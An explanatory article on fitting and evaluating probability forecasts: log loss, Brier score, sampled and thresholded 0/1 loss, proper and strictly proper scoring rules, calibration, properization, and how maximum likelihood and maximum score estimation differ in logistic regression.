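# Fitting and scoring probability forecasts: log-likelihood, proper scoring rules and 0/1 classification error

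## Probability forecasts and the losses used to fit them

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to something that may or may not happen, such as rain tomorrow or a default on a loan. Models that make such forecasts have parameters that are fitted to past outcomes, and the fitting method can change the result. Suppose two analysts have the same unlimited record of an event that happens 70% of the time, and the same model, whose only parameter is the probability of the event. One analyst picks the value that makes the record most likely, and reports 0.7. The other guesses each outcome at random using the model's probability, picks the value at which the guesses match the record most often, and reports 1. They differ because they used different fitting criteria, not because of an arithmetic error or a lack of data. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2019) encountered this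 problem in *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task*, while fitting models of how a listener decides which of two streams of clicks is currently faster. Their appendix reduces the problem to the single event described here.

### Likelihood and the log loss

A yes/no event has a true probability p, but we observe only its outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model assigns the event its own probability, q. In the two analysts' model, q is itself the parameter, but in most models it depends on a parameter θ (or on thousands of them) and on facts about the case, so a credit model might give one borrower a 2% chance of default and another 30%. Fitting the model means choosing θ.

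The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability that the model, with that value, gives to the outcomes that occurred. For independent outcomes this is a product with one factor per case, q if the event happened and 1 − q if it did not. *Maximum Likelihood*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of a sequence of thirteen coin flips with nine heads and four tails. A coin that lands heads with probability θ gives that sequence the probability θ⁹(1 − θ)⁴. The likelihood is about 0.00012 at θ = 0.5 and about 0.00021 at θ = 0.8. It is highest at θ = 9/13, roughly 0.69, where it is about 0.00033.

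Thirteen flips already give tiny numbers, and a product over a million cases would be too small for a computer to store in the ordinary way. So people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per case. Flip the sign to make the terms positive, divide by the number of cases n, and the result is an average of penalties:

−(1/n) × ln(likelihood) = the average of −ln(probability given to the outcome that happened)

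The log loss is the penalty for a single case. For the thirteen flips, the average log loss is 0.693 at θ = 0.5, 0.650 at θ = 0.8 and 0.617 at θ = 9/13. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the θ with the highest likelihood always has the lowest average log loss.

In machine learning, this average is usually called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, and these names can make a familiar method look new. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge introduce "softmax cross-entropy loss" for neural networks and then describe the phrase as a long-winded name for maximum likelihood.

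### Expected loss and finite samples

The average loss over thirteen flips depends partly on luck. The expected loss removes that luck by weighting the loss under each outcome by the outcome's true probability. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the forecast is 0.8. The log loss is 0.223 if the event happens and 1.609 if it doesn't, so the expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 1.609, or about 0.639. We can't calculate this for a real event because we don't know its true probability. But the average loss approaches the expected loss as the number of independent cases grows, which is what "unlimited data" and "the large-sample limit" refer to. Claims about that limit are therefore about which parameter value has the lowest expected loss.

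When an analyst fits a single probability p by maximum likelihood to n flips, the estimate is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7, that is about 0.13 after thirteen flips and less than 0.005 after ten thousand. This error shrinks as data accumulate, but the gap between the two analysts remains even with unlimited data because their methods have different targets.

A model also tends to look better than it is when scored on the finite sample used to fit it. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives a simulated example with numerical outcomes instead of yes/no ones. Lindgren drew 20 data points from a known model and fitted a model of the same form to them. On those 20 points, the fitted model had an average squared error of 1.216, compared with 1.430 for the true model. On 2,000 new points, the true model did better, with an error of 6.684 compared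 with 6.990 for the fitted model. Both errors were higher on the new points because those points covered a wider range, including a noisier part of it. Measuring how good the forecasts are therefore requires data that were not used in the fitting.

### Four losses for one forecast

The log loss is one way to mark a forecast. Three others recur in the literature on fitting and scoring.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (q − y)². It ranges from 0 to 1, whereas the log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when an event given probability 0 happens.

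The thresholded 0/1 loss turns the forecast q into a yes or a no, usually yes if q is above one half. The loss is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over many cases is one minus the accuracy (the share of right answers).

The sampled 0/1 loss scores a random yes-or-no prediction that is yes with probability q. The loss is 1 if the prediction differs from the outcome and 0 if it matches. The expected loss is 1 − q when the event happens (y = 1) and q when it doesn't (y = 0), so in both cases it equals the absolute error, |q − y|.

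A forecast of 0.8 fares as follows:

| Loss | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Thresholded 0/1 loss, threshold one half | 0 | 1 |
| Sampled 0/1 loss, expected value | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 would get the same thresholded 0/1 loss as the 0.8, but the values in the other three rows would change.

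Authors who write "0/1 loss" or "accuracy" may mean either version, and the choice affects the result of a fit. Radillo and colleagues used the sampled version. Their models simulate sensory noise, so the same clicks can produce different responses, and they counted how often one noisy model response disagreed with the response in the data. Work on classifiers usually uses the thresholded version. A further set of University of Cambridge notes defines the loss on held-out data as the share of cases where the model's top-ranked class is wrong. According to the notes, this quantity has no usable derivative, so gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by small downhill steps, cannot minimize it. Practitioners therefore train on cross-entropy and report accuracy.

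### Scoring rules, their sign and their scale

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. All four losses are scoring rules, if we take the expected value of the sampled loss.

Sources differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward, so their logarithmic score is ln q rather than −ln q, and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty and report that most of the more recent literature does the same. The Python library scikit-learn also follows this convention in its *brier_score_loss* function. Below, lower scores are better, and formulas from sources that use the opposite convention have their signs reversed.

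Brier scores can also be misread because the formula has two versions. Brier's original adds up the squared errors for every class, so a yes/no event counts twice, once for "rain" and once for "no rain", and the worst possible score is 2. The version in the table counts the event once. As Lindgren notes, the factor of 2 is a matter of tradition and doesn't affect which forecast does best. But the same forecasts can have a published score of 0.19 under the original formula and 0.095 under the one in the table.

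### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability is never worse in expectation than reporting some other number. Write S(q, p) for the expected score of a forecast q when the true probability is p. Then the rule is proper if

S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and every q.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so that the truth is the only best report.

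The word "strictly" matters because a rule can be proper and still useless. A rule that scored every forecast zero would be proper, since no forecast would do better than the truth. The log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The thresholded 0/1 loss, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly so. When p is 0.7, every report above one half does equally well. The sampled 0/1 loss isn't proper at all. When p is 0.7, its best report is 1, which is the second analyst's answer. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching material, sets the proof as an exercise on the absolute error, and Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, warns against using the absolute error because it favours forecasts of 0 or 1. "Fitting by accuracy" can therefore either leave the probability undetermined or drive it to an extreme.

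### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts of rain are calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and their outcomes, so a single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early check of this sort on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, which is about right, but only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. It rained more often when forecasts were higher, but the highest forecasts were much too high, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust them.

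Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a smaller example of Brier's, rain fell on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On the scale of the table above, that constant forecast scores 0.21, worse than the score of about 0.095 for the ten varied forecasts actually issued. Gneiting and Raftery use "sharpness" to mean how concentrated the forecasts are, and argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

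### Origins and uses

The two main scores, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, both began as ways to check or encourage human forecasters. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, wanted to check forecasts without giving forecasters a reason to hedge or to engage in "playing the system". The logarithmic score dates back at least to Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society the previous September. Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory.

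Scores of this kind now serve three purposes, which are easy to run together because the same formula can serve all of them.

One use of a scoring rule is to fit a model. The analyst computes the average score over the data for each candidate parameter θ and keeps the θ with the lowest average. Only an optimisation routine responds to the score, so there is no forecaster whose honesty matters. Waghmare and Ziegel describe maximum likelihood as the special case in which the score is the log loss, and any other strictly proper score could be used instead. If the model can reproduce the true probabilities, and under some technical conditions, the fitted parameter approaches the true one as the data grow, though how quickly depends on the score.

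Proper scores are also used to compare forecasters, or finished models, that have already made their forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules* gives an example in which Alice and Babur predict a long run of independent events, each with probability p. Alice believes the probability is p, Babur believes it is some other number, and Alice scores better in the long run under any strictly proper score. The comparison is fair only if both forecast the same events. Gneiting and Raftery point out that weather is much more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, so a forecaster with more predictable weather can get the better score with less skill. When two forecasters are both wrong, different proper scores can rank them differently, even on unlimited data.

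Scores can also determine a forecaster's pay or standing, and a forecaster who knows the rule in advance can respond to it. Suppose Babur believes the probability of an event is p but is tempted to announce a more extreme probability. Under a strictly proper score, doing so worsens the score Babur should expect. Forecasting platforms rely on this. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgement Open evaluates its participants with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score. The argument assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score. A contestant who gains only by finishing first may do better by exaggerating.

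## Fitting a single probability

A few lines of algebra explain why one analyst in the opening example reported 0.7 and the other 1. With p as the true probability and q as the fitted one, the expected loss is

p × (loss if the event happens) + (1 − p) × (loss if it doesn't).

Replacing p with the observed share of events in a finite record makes the same expression equal the average loss over that record. Fitting a probability to thirteen flips with nine heads therefore uses the same algebra, with 9/13 for p.

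### Log loss and Brier score

For the log loss, the expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its derivative with respect to q is

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for 0 < q < 1, so the derivative has the same sign as q − p. The loss falls as q increases to p and rises after that, so its only minimum is at q = p. Gradient descent with small enough steps will converge to this minimum from any starting point between 0 and 1.

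The minimum isn't zero. When p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.611. This is the entropy of the event, the loss that remains even for someone who knows p. Any other forecast loses more, and the excess is

L(q) − L(p) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.7, it is 0.082 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.154 for a forecast of 0.9. These are losses per case, so they add up. If the event happened in exactly 70 of 100 cases, the likelihood at q = 0.7 is e^(100 × 0.1537), or about 4.7 million, times the likelihood at q = 0.9.

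The Brier score needs even less work. Its expected value is

B(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

with derivative 2(q − p), so again the only minimum is at q = p. The part nobody can avoid is p(1 − p), or 0.21 here, and the excess is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.7 and have the same excess, 0.04. Under the log loss the 0.9 costs nearly twice as much extra as the 0.5, because the logarithm punishes a forecast more heavily as it approaches a certainty that the facts don't support.

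Brier knew that the score is lowest at the observed frequency and expected forecasters to discover this themselves. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, quotes Brier's prediction that they would soon stop trying to beat the score by forecasting only "zeros and unities". Brier added that someone with no forecasting skill would do best to give the long-run frequency every time, and would have no reason to keep naming the most frequent class.

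Both derivations start from a loss and check where its minimum lies. A set of lecture slides, also titled *Proper Scoring Rules*, goes in the other direction and asks which losses have their minimum in the right place. Suppose a forecast q costs ℓ(q) when the event happens and ℓ(1 − q) when it doesn't. For the derivative of the expected loss to vanish at q = p, whatever p is, the function ℓ must satisfy

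p ℓ′(p) = (1 − p) ℓ′(1 − p).

Choosing ℓ′(p) = −1/p makes both sides equal to −1, and integrating it gives −ln p, the log loss. Choosing ℓ′(p) = −2(1 − p) also balances the two sides and gives (1 − p)², the Brier score. More generally, ℓ′(p) = −(1 − p)w(p) balances them for any positive function w with w(p) = w(1 − p). The derivative of the expected loss is then w(q)(q − p), which changes sign only at q = p. For the Brier score, w is the constant 2. For the log loss, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

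### Sampled 0/1 loss

A random guess that is yes with probability q can be wrong in two ways: the event occurs and the guess is no, or the event doesn't occur and the guess is yes. The expected sampled loss is therefore

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p − q(2p − 1).

This is linear in q. With p = 0.7 it equals 0.7 − 0.4q, so the loss falls as q rises, from 0.42 at the true value of 0.7 to its minimum of 0.30 at q = 1. When p is below one half, the loss rises with q and the best q is 0. When p is exactly one half, every q gives the same loss. Radillo and colleagues, who derive this formula, credit the result to earlier work by Friedman and others.

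A model with the correct probability does badly here because its guesses are random and independent of the outcomes. At q = 0.7, even a perfect copy of the process that produced the data would match an outcome with probability only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always predicts yes would match 70% of the time. The criterion therefore favours a model with less variability than the data have.

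The sampled loss equals the absolute error in expectation, which gives another way to see this result. A median minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. Norton recalls that Brier and Allen made this point in 1951 about temperature forecasts, where whether a forecaster should give the most probable temperature, the median or the mean depends on the statistic used for scoring. For temperatures the three may lie close together. For an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability 0.7, the mean is 0.7 but the median is 1.

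The fitted value therefore shows only whether p is above or below one half. True probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both give a fitted value of 1. More data make it more certain which side of one half p is on, but don't show how far away it is. In thirteen flips of a coin with p = 0.7, there is about a 6% chance that tails outnumber heads, which makes the fitted value 0. That chance approaches zero as the number of flips grows, so the fitted value settles on 1.

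### Thresholded 0/1 loss

Suppose the true probability p is 0.7 and a fitted probability q counts as a yes when it is above 0.5 and a no when it is below. The expected 0/1 loss is then 0.3 for every q above 0.5 and 0.7 for every q below it. The true value of 0.7 minimises this loss, but so does every other value above 0.5, up to and including 1. An analyst who fits q by minimising the loss will report whichever of these values the software returns, perhaps the starting value.

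When q is exactly 0.5, the classification error depends on the tie-breaking rule, which varies between authors. If yes requires q to be strictly above one half, the forecast counts as a no and its error is 0.70. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) assigns a tie an error of one half whatever the outcome. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) lists three conventions for ties: credit both classes as correct, credit one of them by a fixed order, or credit neither.

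The treatment of ties affects whether the rule is proper. If a tie counts as correct for both classes, a forecast of 0.5 always has a loss of 0. When p is 0.7, it therefore beats the true forecast, which has an expected loss of 0.30, so the rule is improper. If a tie counts as wrong for both classes, the rule fails when p is 0.5, because the true forecast always has a loss of 1 while a forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.5. Breaking ties in a fixed order or giving each tie a loss of one half avoids both problems.

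The expected losses for p = 0.7, with a tie counted as a no, are as follows.

| Expected loss | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Sampled 0/1 loss | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Thresholded 0/1 loss | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Three of the four entries in the last column agree because, for a forecast of 1, the loss on each outcome is either 0 or 1 under the Brier score and both 0/1 losses. Only the log loss differs. The second analyst's answer minimizes the sampled loss but has the worst possible log loss, because it assigned zero probability to a result that occurred in 30% of cases.

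### What a proper score looks like as a picture

The table fixes p and varies q. Holding q fixed and varying p shows why some rules are proper and others aren't. For a fixed forecast, the expected loss under any scoring rule is a straight line in p, because p enters only as a weight on the two possible losses. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) defines a proper rule in terms of this linear function. A forecaster who honestly reports p has expected loss S(p, p), which can be graphed against p alongside the lines. The line for each forecast q meets this graph at p = q. The rule is proper if no line passes below the graph.

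Under a proper rule, then, each line touches the graph from above without crossing it, so the graph is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) attributes to Savage (1971) the theorem that every proper rule has a concave graph and every concave graph comes from some proper rule. The excess loss of a forecast is the vertical gap between its line and the graph, which is called a Bregman divergence. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log loss and the squared distance (q − p)² for the Brier score.

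For the thresholded loss, the expected loss of an honest forecast is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so its graph is a tent that peaks at 0.5 in the middle. All forecasts above one half have the same expected loss, the line 1 − p. This line never passes below the tent, so the rule is proper. But it touches the tent along the whole right-hand side, not just at p = q, so the rule isn't strictly proper.

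The sampled loss fails differently. Its expected value under an honest forecast is 2p(1 − p), which is concave in p, as it should be. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, point out that the Brier score has the same expected value under an honest forecast. (They mean Brier's original version, which counts both classes, so at p = 0.7 the value is 0.42 and not 0.21.) The two rules therefore differ in expectation only when the forecaster reports something other than p. At p = 0.7, a forecast of 1 has an expected sampled loss of 1 − p = 0.30, which is lower than the 0.42 for an honest forecast.

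The absolute error measures how far a forecast q is from the outcome, not how far it is from the true probability p. The squared error also compares the forecast with the outcome, but its expected value is (q − p)² plus a term that doesn't involve q. The difference between two forecasters' expected Brier scores therefore equals the difference between their squared distances from p, even though p is unknown. *Evaluating probability forecasts* notes that no scoring rule has an expected value equal to |q − p| plus a term that doesn't involve q.

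### From squared error to absolute error

The Brier score and the sampled loss are closer relatives than their answers suggest. Both belong to the family |q − y|^a, with exponent a = 2 for the Brier score and a = 1 for the expected sampled loss. Varying the exponent shows how one answer turns into the other. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)^a + (1 − p)q^a.

For a above 1 this is a bowl-shaped function of q, and setting its derivative to zero gives

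q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(a − 1)).

The odds of the best forecast are the true odds raised to the power 1/(a − 1). With p = 0.7, the true odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. At a = 1.5, the power is 2, so the odds are 5.44 and the best q is 0.845. At a = 3, the power is one half, so the odds are 1.53 and the best q is 0.604. The power equals 1 only at a = 2. The table gives the best forecast for a few other cases.

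| True probability | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.881 | 0.599 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.7 | 0.9998 | 0.845 | 0.7 | 0.604 |
| 0.9 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Exponents below 2 push forecasts towards 0 and 1, and exponents above 2 pull them towards one half. As a falls to 1, the power 1/(a − 1) grows without limit, and the forecast for every probability above one half goes to 1. Below a = 1 the expected loss is concave, so the formula gives the worst forecast, and the best is either 0 or 1.

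Brehmer and Gneiting work this out for forecasts of a numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, that give the probability that the quantity will be at most x, for every x. Their score adds up |q − y|^a over all values of x, so the problem at each x is the single-event problem above. They observe that when a > 1, the true distribution and the best report correspond one-to-one.

One can sometimes recover the probability p from a model fitted with the wrong exponent, even though the score is improper. For example, a fitted value of 0.845 at a = 1.5 has odds of 5.44. Raising these odds to the power a − 1, which here means taking the square root, gives odds of 2.33, or p = 0.7. This doesn't work at a = 1, because every p above one half leads to the same fitted value. The thresholded loss has the same problem, although it is proper. So whether a score is proper doesn't determine whether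 one can recover p from a fit.

In practice, rounding can make the inversion impossible well before a reaches 1. At a = 1.1, the best report for a true probability of 0.9 is only about three parts in ten billion below 1. A computer that keeps seven significant digits will store it as 1, and no formula can then recover the true probability. The inversion also requires knowing which exponent produced the fit, and it assumes that the model can take the distorted value, as a single free probability can.

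Norton studies the same family for a different purpose. Some philosophers argue that a person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, since any others would be further from the truth whatever happened. Their proofs measure distance from the truth with the Brier score or something like it. Norton finds that with more than two possible outcomes, changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to break the proof. In one of Norton's examples there are 28 outcomes, all held to the same degree, and an exponent of 4. The lowest loss comes from assigning 1/4 to each, for a total of 7 where probabilities would add up to 1. (The odds formula agrees: true odds of 1 to 27, raised to the power 1/3, are 1 to 3.)

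Norton concludes that closeness to the truth doesn't by itself single out the squared error, and that those who pick it have assumed what they set out to prove. The objection has force against the philosophical argument, but it matters little when these scores are used for fitting, because an analyst who wants q to be a probability states that aim at the outset and can choose a score that achieves it. Norton accepts this use of the scores for the related task of eliciting someone's probabilities.

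### Is accuracy an improper score?

Statisticians often say that accuracy is an improper scoring rule, and many of them link to a blog post by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, *Damage Caused by Classification* (2017). Harrell objects that accuracy is discontinuous. Moving one forecast from 0.0001 below the threshold to 0.0001 above it changes the accuracy by 1/N, where N is the number of cases, while a move of any size that stays on one side of the threshold changes nothing. He also objects that accuracy is improper, because an analyst can maximise it by choosing the wrong predictors and giving them the wrong weights.

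The evidence for the second complaint is a simulation with 400 subjects, 57% of whom have the outcome. The true log odds of the outcome (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) are 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men. Harrell fitted four logistic regressions, models in which the log odds are a weighted sum of the predictors, using age, sex, both or neither. A likelihood-based test showed that both predictors mattered, but the model with age alone had the highest accuracy. The model with no predictors, which predicts the outcome for everybody, was right 57.3% of the time, barely worse than the model with sex alone.

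Brehmer and Gneiting agree that accuracy has serious limitations as a measure of performance, and cite Harrell's textbook approvingly on the point. But they reject the word "improper", and a footnote names Harrell's blog posts as the source of the error. Their argument is constructive. Take any scoring rule S, proper or not, and suppose that for every belief p there is a best report p*, the one with the lowest expected loss under S. Define a new rule S* that accepts the report p but charges for it as though the forecaster had said p*:

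S*(p, y) = S(p*, y).

The new rule is proper because a forecaster who believes p and reports p receives the loss for p*, which by definition has the lowest expected value available. Reporting any other r brings the loss for r*, which can't be lower in expectation. Brehmer and Gneiting call this procedure properization. It makes the strategic adjustment for the forecaster, who then has no reason to make it.

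Under the sampled loss, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 1. The construction therefore replaces a forecast of 0.7 with 1 and scores it by absolute error, which is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. Similarly, it replaces a forecast of 0.3 with 0. The result is the 0/1 loss with a threshold of one half. The construction makes this loss proper, but it isn't strictly proper because every forecast above one half is replaced with 1. Applied to the power loss with a = 1.5, the construction scores a forecast of 0.7 as though it were 0.845. Each forecast then has a different replacement, so the new rule is strictly proper.

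Brehmer and Gneiting are right by the definition of "proper", because no forecast has a lower expected thresholded loss than the true probability, as the calculation with p = 0.7 showed. A rule that is proper for each subject is also proper for the average over subjects, however much their probabilities differ. Harrell's simulation therefore needs a different explanation from the one Kolassa gives in a 2018 discussion thread, *Is accuracy an improper scoring rule in a binary classification setting*, where he cites it as a case in which accuracy becomes improper because the subjects don't all have the same probability.

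For a 40-year-old man, the true log odds are 0.35 (a probability of 0.59), so the best guess is yes. For a woman of the same age, they are −0.4 (a probability of 0.40), so the best guess is no. A model that ignores sex must give both the same answer, so it will be wrong more often than necessary about one of them. The true probabilities therefore also have higher expected accuracy than the model without sex, as long as the population includes people of about that age. The reversed ranking must come from chance, either in the outcomes of the 400 subjects or in the coefficients fitted to them.

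Harrell still has a good argument, but it is about sensitivity. Sex changes the best guess only for people between the two age cut-offs, roughly 31 to 50, so accuracy can reflect the effect of sex only through them. The likelihood uses all 400 subjects, and it detected an effect that accuracy ranked the wrong way round. The current version of the post, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, has dropped the stronger claim from the sentence in question and calls accuracy "not a strictly proper scoring rule", although "improper" is still in the title. *SLEP025* (Lorentzen, 2025), a rejected proposal to stop scikit-learn from scoring classifiers by accuracy by default, uses the same wording.

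Kolassa's main argument in the thread, however, is that accuracy isn't, strictly speaking, a scoring rule, because it compares a yes or no answer with the outcome and doesn't use a probability, so asking whether it is proper is a category mistake. It becomes a scoring rule only when someone adds a method for turning probabilities into answers. This seems right, and it explains much of the confusion, because whether the resulting rule is proper depends on the method. Answering yes at random with probability q gives the sampled loss, which is improper. A threshold at one half gives a proper rule, but other thresholds need more care.

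Suppose that a forecast counts as a yes if it is at least 0.6 and as a no otherwise, that either kind of error has a loss of 1, and that the true probability p is 0.55. The honest forecast of 0.55 counts as a no, which is wrong whenever the event happens, so its expected loss is 0.55. A forecast of 0.65 counts as a yes and has an expected loss of 0.45. The rule is improper because exaggerating lowers the expected loss. The same is true for every p strictly between 0.5 and 0.6, where yes is the better guess but an honest forecast counts as a no. When both kinds of error have the same loss, any threshold other than one half creates such a range.

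Changing the error costs can fix this. A second answer in the thread keeps the threshold of 0.6 and the cost of 1 for a false yes, but lowers the cost of a missed event to 2/3. With p = 0.55, the honest forecast then has an expected cost of 0.55 × 2/3, or about 0.37, while the exaggerated one still has an expected cost of 0.45. At p = 0.6, yes and no both have an expected cost of 0.40, so someone with those costs would be indifferent exactly at the threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the general rule that, for a threshold θ, the costs of a false yes and a missed event are in the ratio θ to 1 − θ. Parry (2016) shows in *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification* that one can construct a proper score for any misclassification costs the user chooses.

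Weighting the two kinds of error to match the threshold makes such a rule proper but can't make it strictly proper, so a fitted probability can still be far from the true one. Kolassa imagines a disease where missing a case is so much worse than treating a healthy person that doctors treat at any probability above 0.2. If the true probability is 0.7, a model that predicts 0.25 leads to the same treatment as a correct model and has the same accuracy, 70%, even though it wrongly implies that most such patients don't have the disease.

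## Fitting a regression when the model is right

Most models give different probabilities to different cases. For yes/no events the usual choice is logistic regression, in which the log odds are a straight line in a covariate x (a measured fact about the case, such as a borrower's income). If the line is a + bx, the fitted probability is

q(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx))).

When b is positive, this is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and crosses one half where a + bx = 0. If the true coefficients are a = −1 and b = 2, the probability of the event is 0.269 at x = 0, one half at x = 0.5 and 0.731 at x = 1. Given enough data, maximum likelihood recovers both coefficients, while fitting by accuracy recovers only their ratio.

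### Boundary and scale

Multiplying both coefficients by any k > 0 gives the line k(−1 + 2x), which still crosses zero at x = 0.5. Every case therefore keeps its predicted yes or no, and the accuracy is the same on any data set. But the fitted probabilities change. At x = 1, the fitted probability is 0.525 for k = 0.1, the true 0.731 for k = 1, and 0.99995 for k = 10.

The table gives the expected losses when half the cases have x = 0 and half have x = 1.

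| | k = 0.1 | k = 1 (true) | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted probability at x = 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Thresholded 0/1 loss | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Sampled 0/1 loss | 0.488 | 0.393 | 0.269 |
| Brier score | 0.239 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| Log loss | 0.671 | 0.582 | 2.689 |

Statisticians say a criterion identifies a quantity if, with unlimited data, only one value of that quantity is best. Accuracy can identify the boundary at x = 0.5 but not the scale of the coefficients, which sets how steep the curve is.

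The sampled 0/1 loss depends on the scale k, but no finite k minimises it. As with a single probability, the loss falls as q moves towards 1 where p is above one half, and towards 0 where p is below. Increasing k moves q in these directions at every x, so the loss keeps falling as k goes to infinity and the curve approaches a step function.

On a finite record, some step also always does at least as well as the logistic curve. The curve is an average of steps, because q(x) equals the probability that a step placed at random around the boundary lies to the left of x. The curve's sampled loss is therefore the average of those steps' thresholded losses, and at least one step must have a loss no higher than that average.

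### What maximum likelihood recovers

Because the log loss is strictly proper, the best curve with unlimited data matches the true probability at every x that occurs. Two values of x are enough to determine the line a + bx. For example, if the log odds are −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, then a must be −1 and b must be 2.

This requires the logistic form to be correct, the cases to be a random sample, and x to take at least two values. With several covariates, none of them may be an exact linear combination of the others and the constant. Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, also require the expected log-likelihood to be finite and to have a maximum at finite coefficients, and the logarithms of q and 1 − q to be strictly concave in the log odds, as they are for the logistic curve. The maximum is then unique, and the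 estimates converge to it. If the logistic form is wrong, the estimates converge to what Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls a "least false" value. The classification boundary given by that value may differ from the most accurate one.

The fit is also easy to compute. The derivative of the log loss with respect to q has q(1 − q) in its denominator, and the slope of the logistic curve is q(1 − q), so the two cancel and the derivative with respect to the log odds is q − y, the forecast minus the outcome. The average loss is convex in a and b, so small downhill steps lead to the minimum from any starting point.

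With 1,000 cases, half at x = 0 and half at x = 1, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.14, against a true value of 2. With 4,000 cases, it is about 0.07. At this square-root rate, halving the standard error takes four times the data.

### Maximum score estimation

*Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (Manski, 1975) introduced an econometric method that fits by accuracy. In this model, the event happens when a hidden quantity, a + bx + u, is positive, where u stands for everything about the case that the analyst doesn't observe. Logistic regression assumes that u has the same logistic distribution at every x. Manski's method assumes only that the median of u is zero at every x, so that the event is more likely than not exactly when a + bx is positive. The maximum score estimate is the set of coefficients whose yes/no predictions are right most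 often.

That assumption allows probability curves that are not logistic. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, give an example where the spread of u grows so quickly with the covariate that the probability of the event rises from near 0 to a peak and then falls back towards one half. The event is still more likely than not on one side of a boundary, and maximum score estimation converges to that boundary. Manski and Thompson also fitted logistic regressions to simulated data whose errors had unequal spread. The size of the resulting bias depended heavily on how the spread varied and where the covariate was centred. The bias was already close to its large-sample value in the samples they used, so more data would not have removed it.

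Accuracy is the same for every k, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Manski and Thompson scale the coefficient vector to length 1, which turns (−1, 2) into (−0.447, 0.894). Others set one coefficient to 1. In the example, setting the slope to 1 makes the intercept −0.5.

Logistic regression fixes the spread of u by convention. If the true spread were twice as large, all the log odds would halve and the maximum likelihood estimates would be −0.5 and 1. Logistic regression therefore estimates the size of the coefficients relative to the noise, and that ratio is needed to turn a boundary into probabilities. Maximum score estimation doesn't give this ratio. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) points out that the method shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, so it can't show how much a covariate changes the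 probability.

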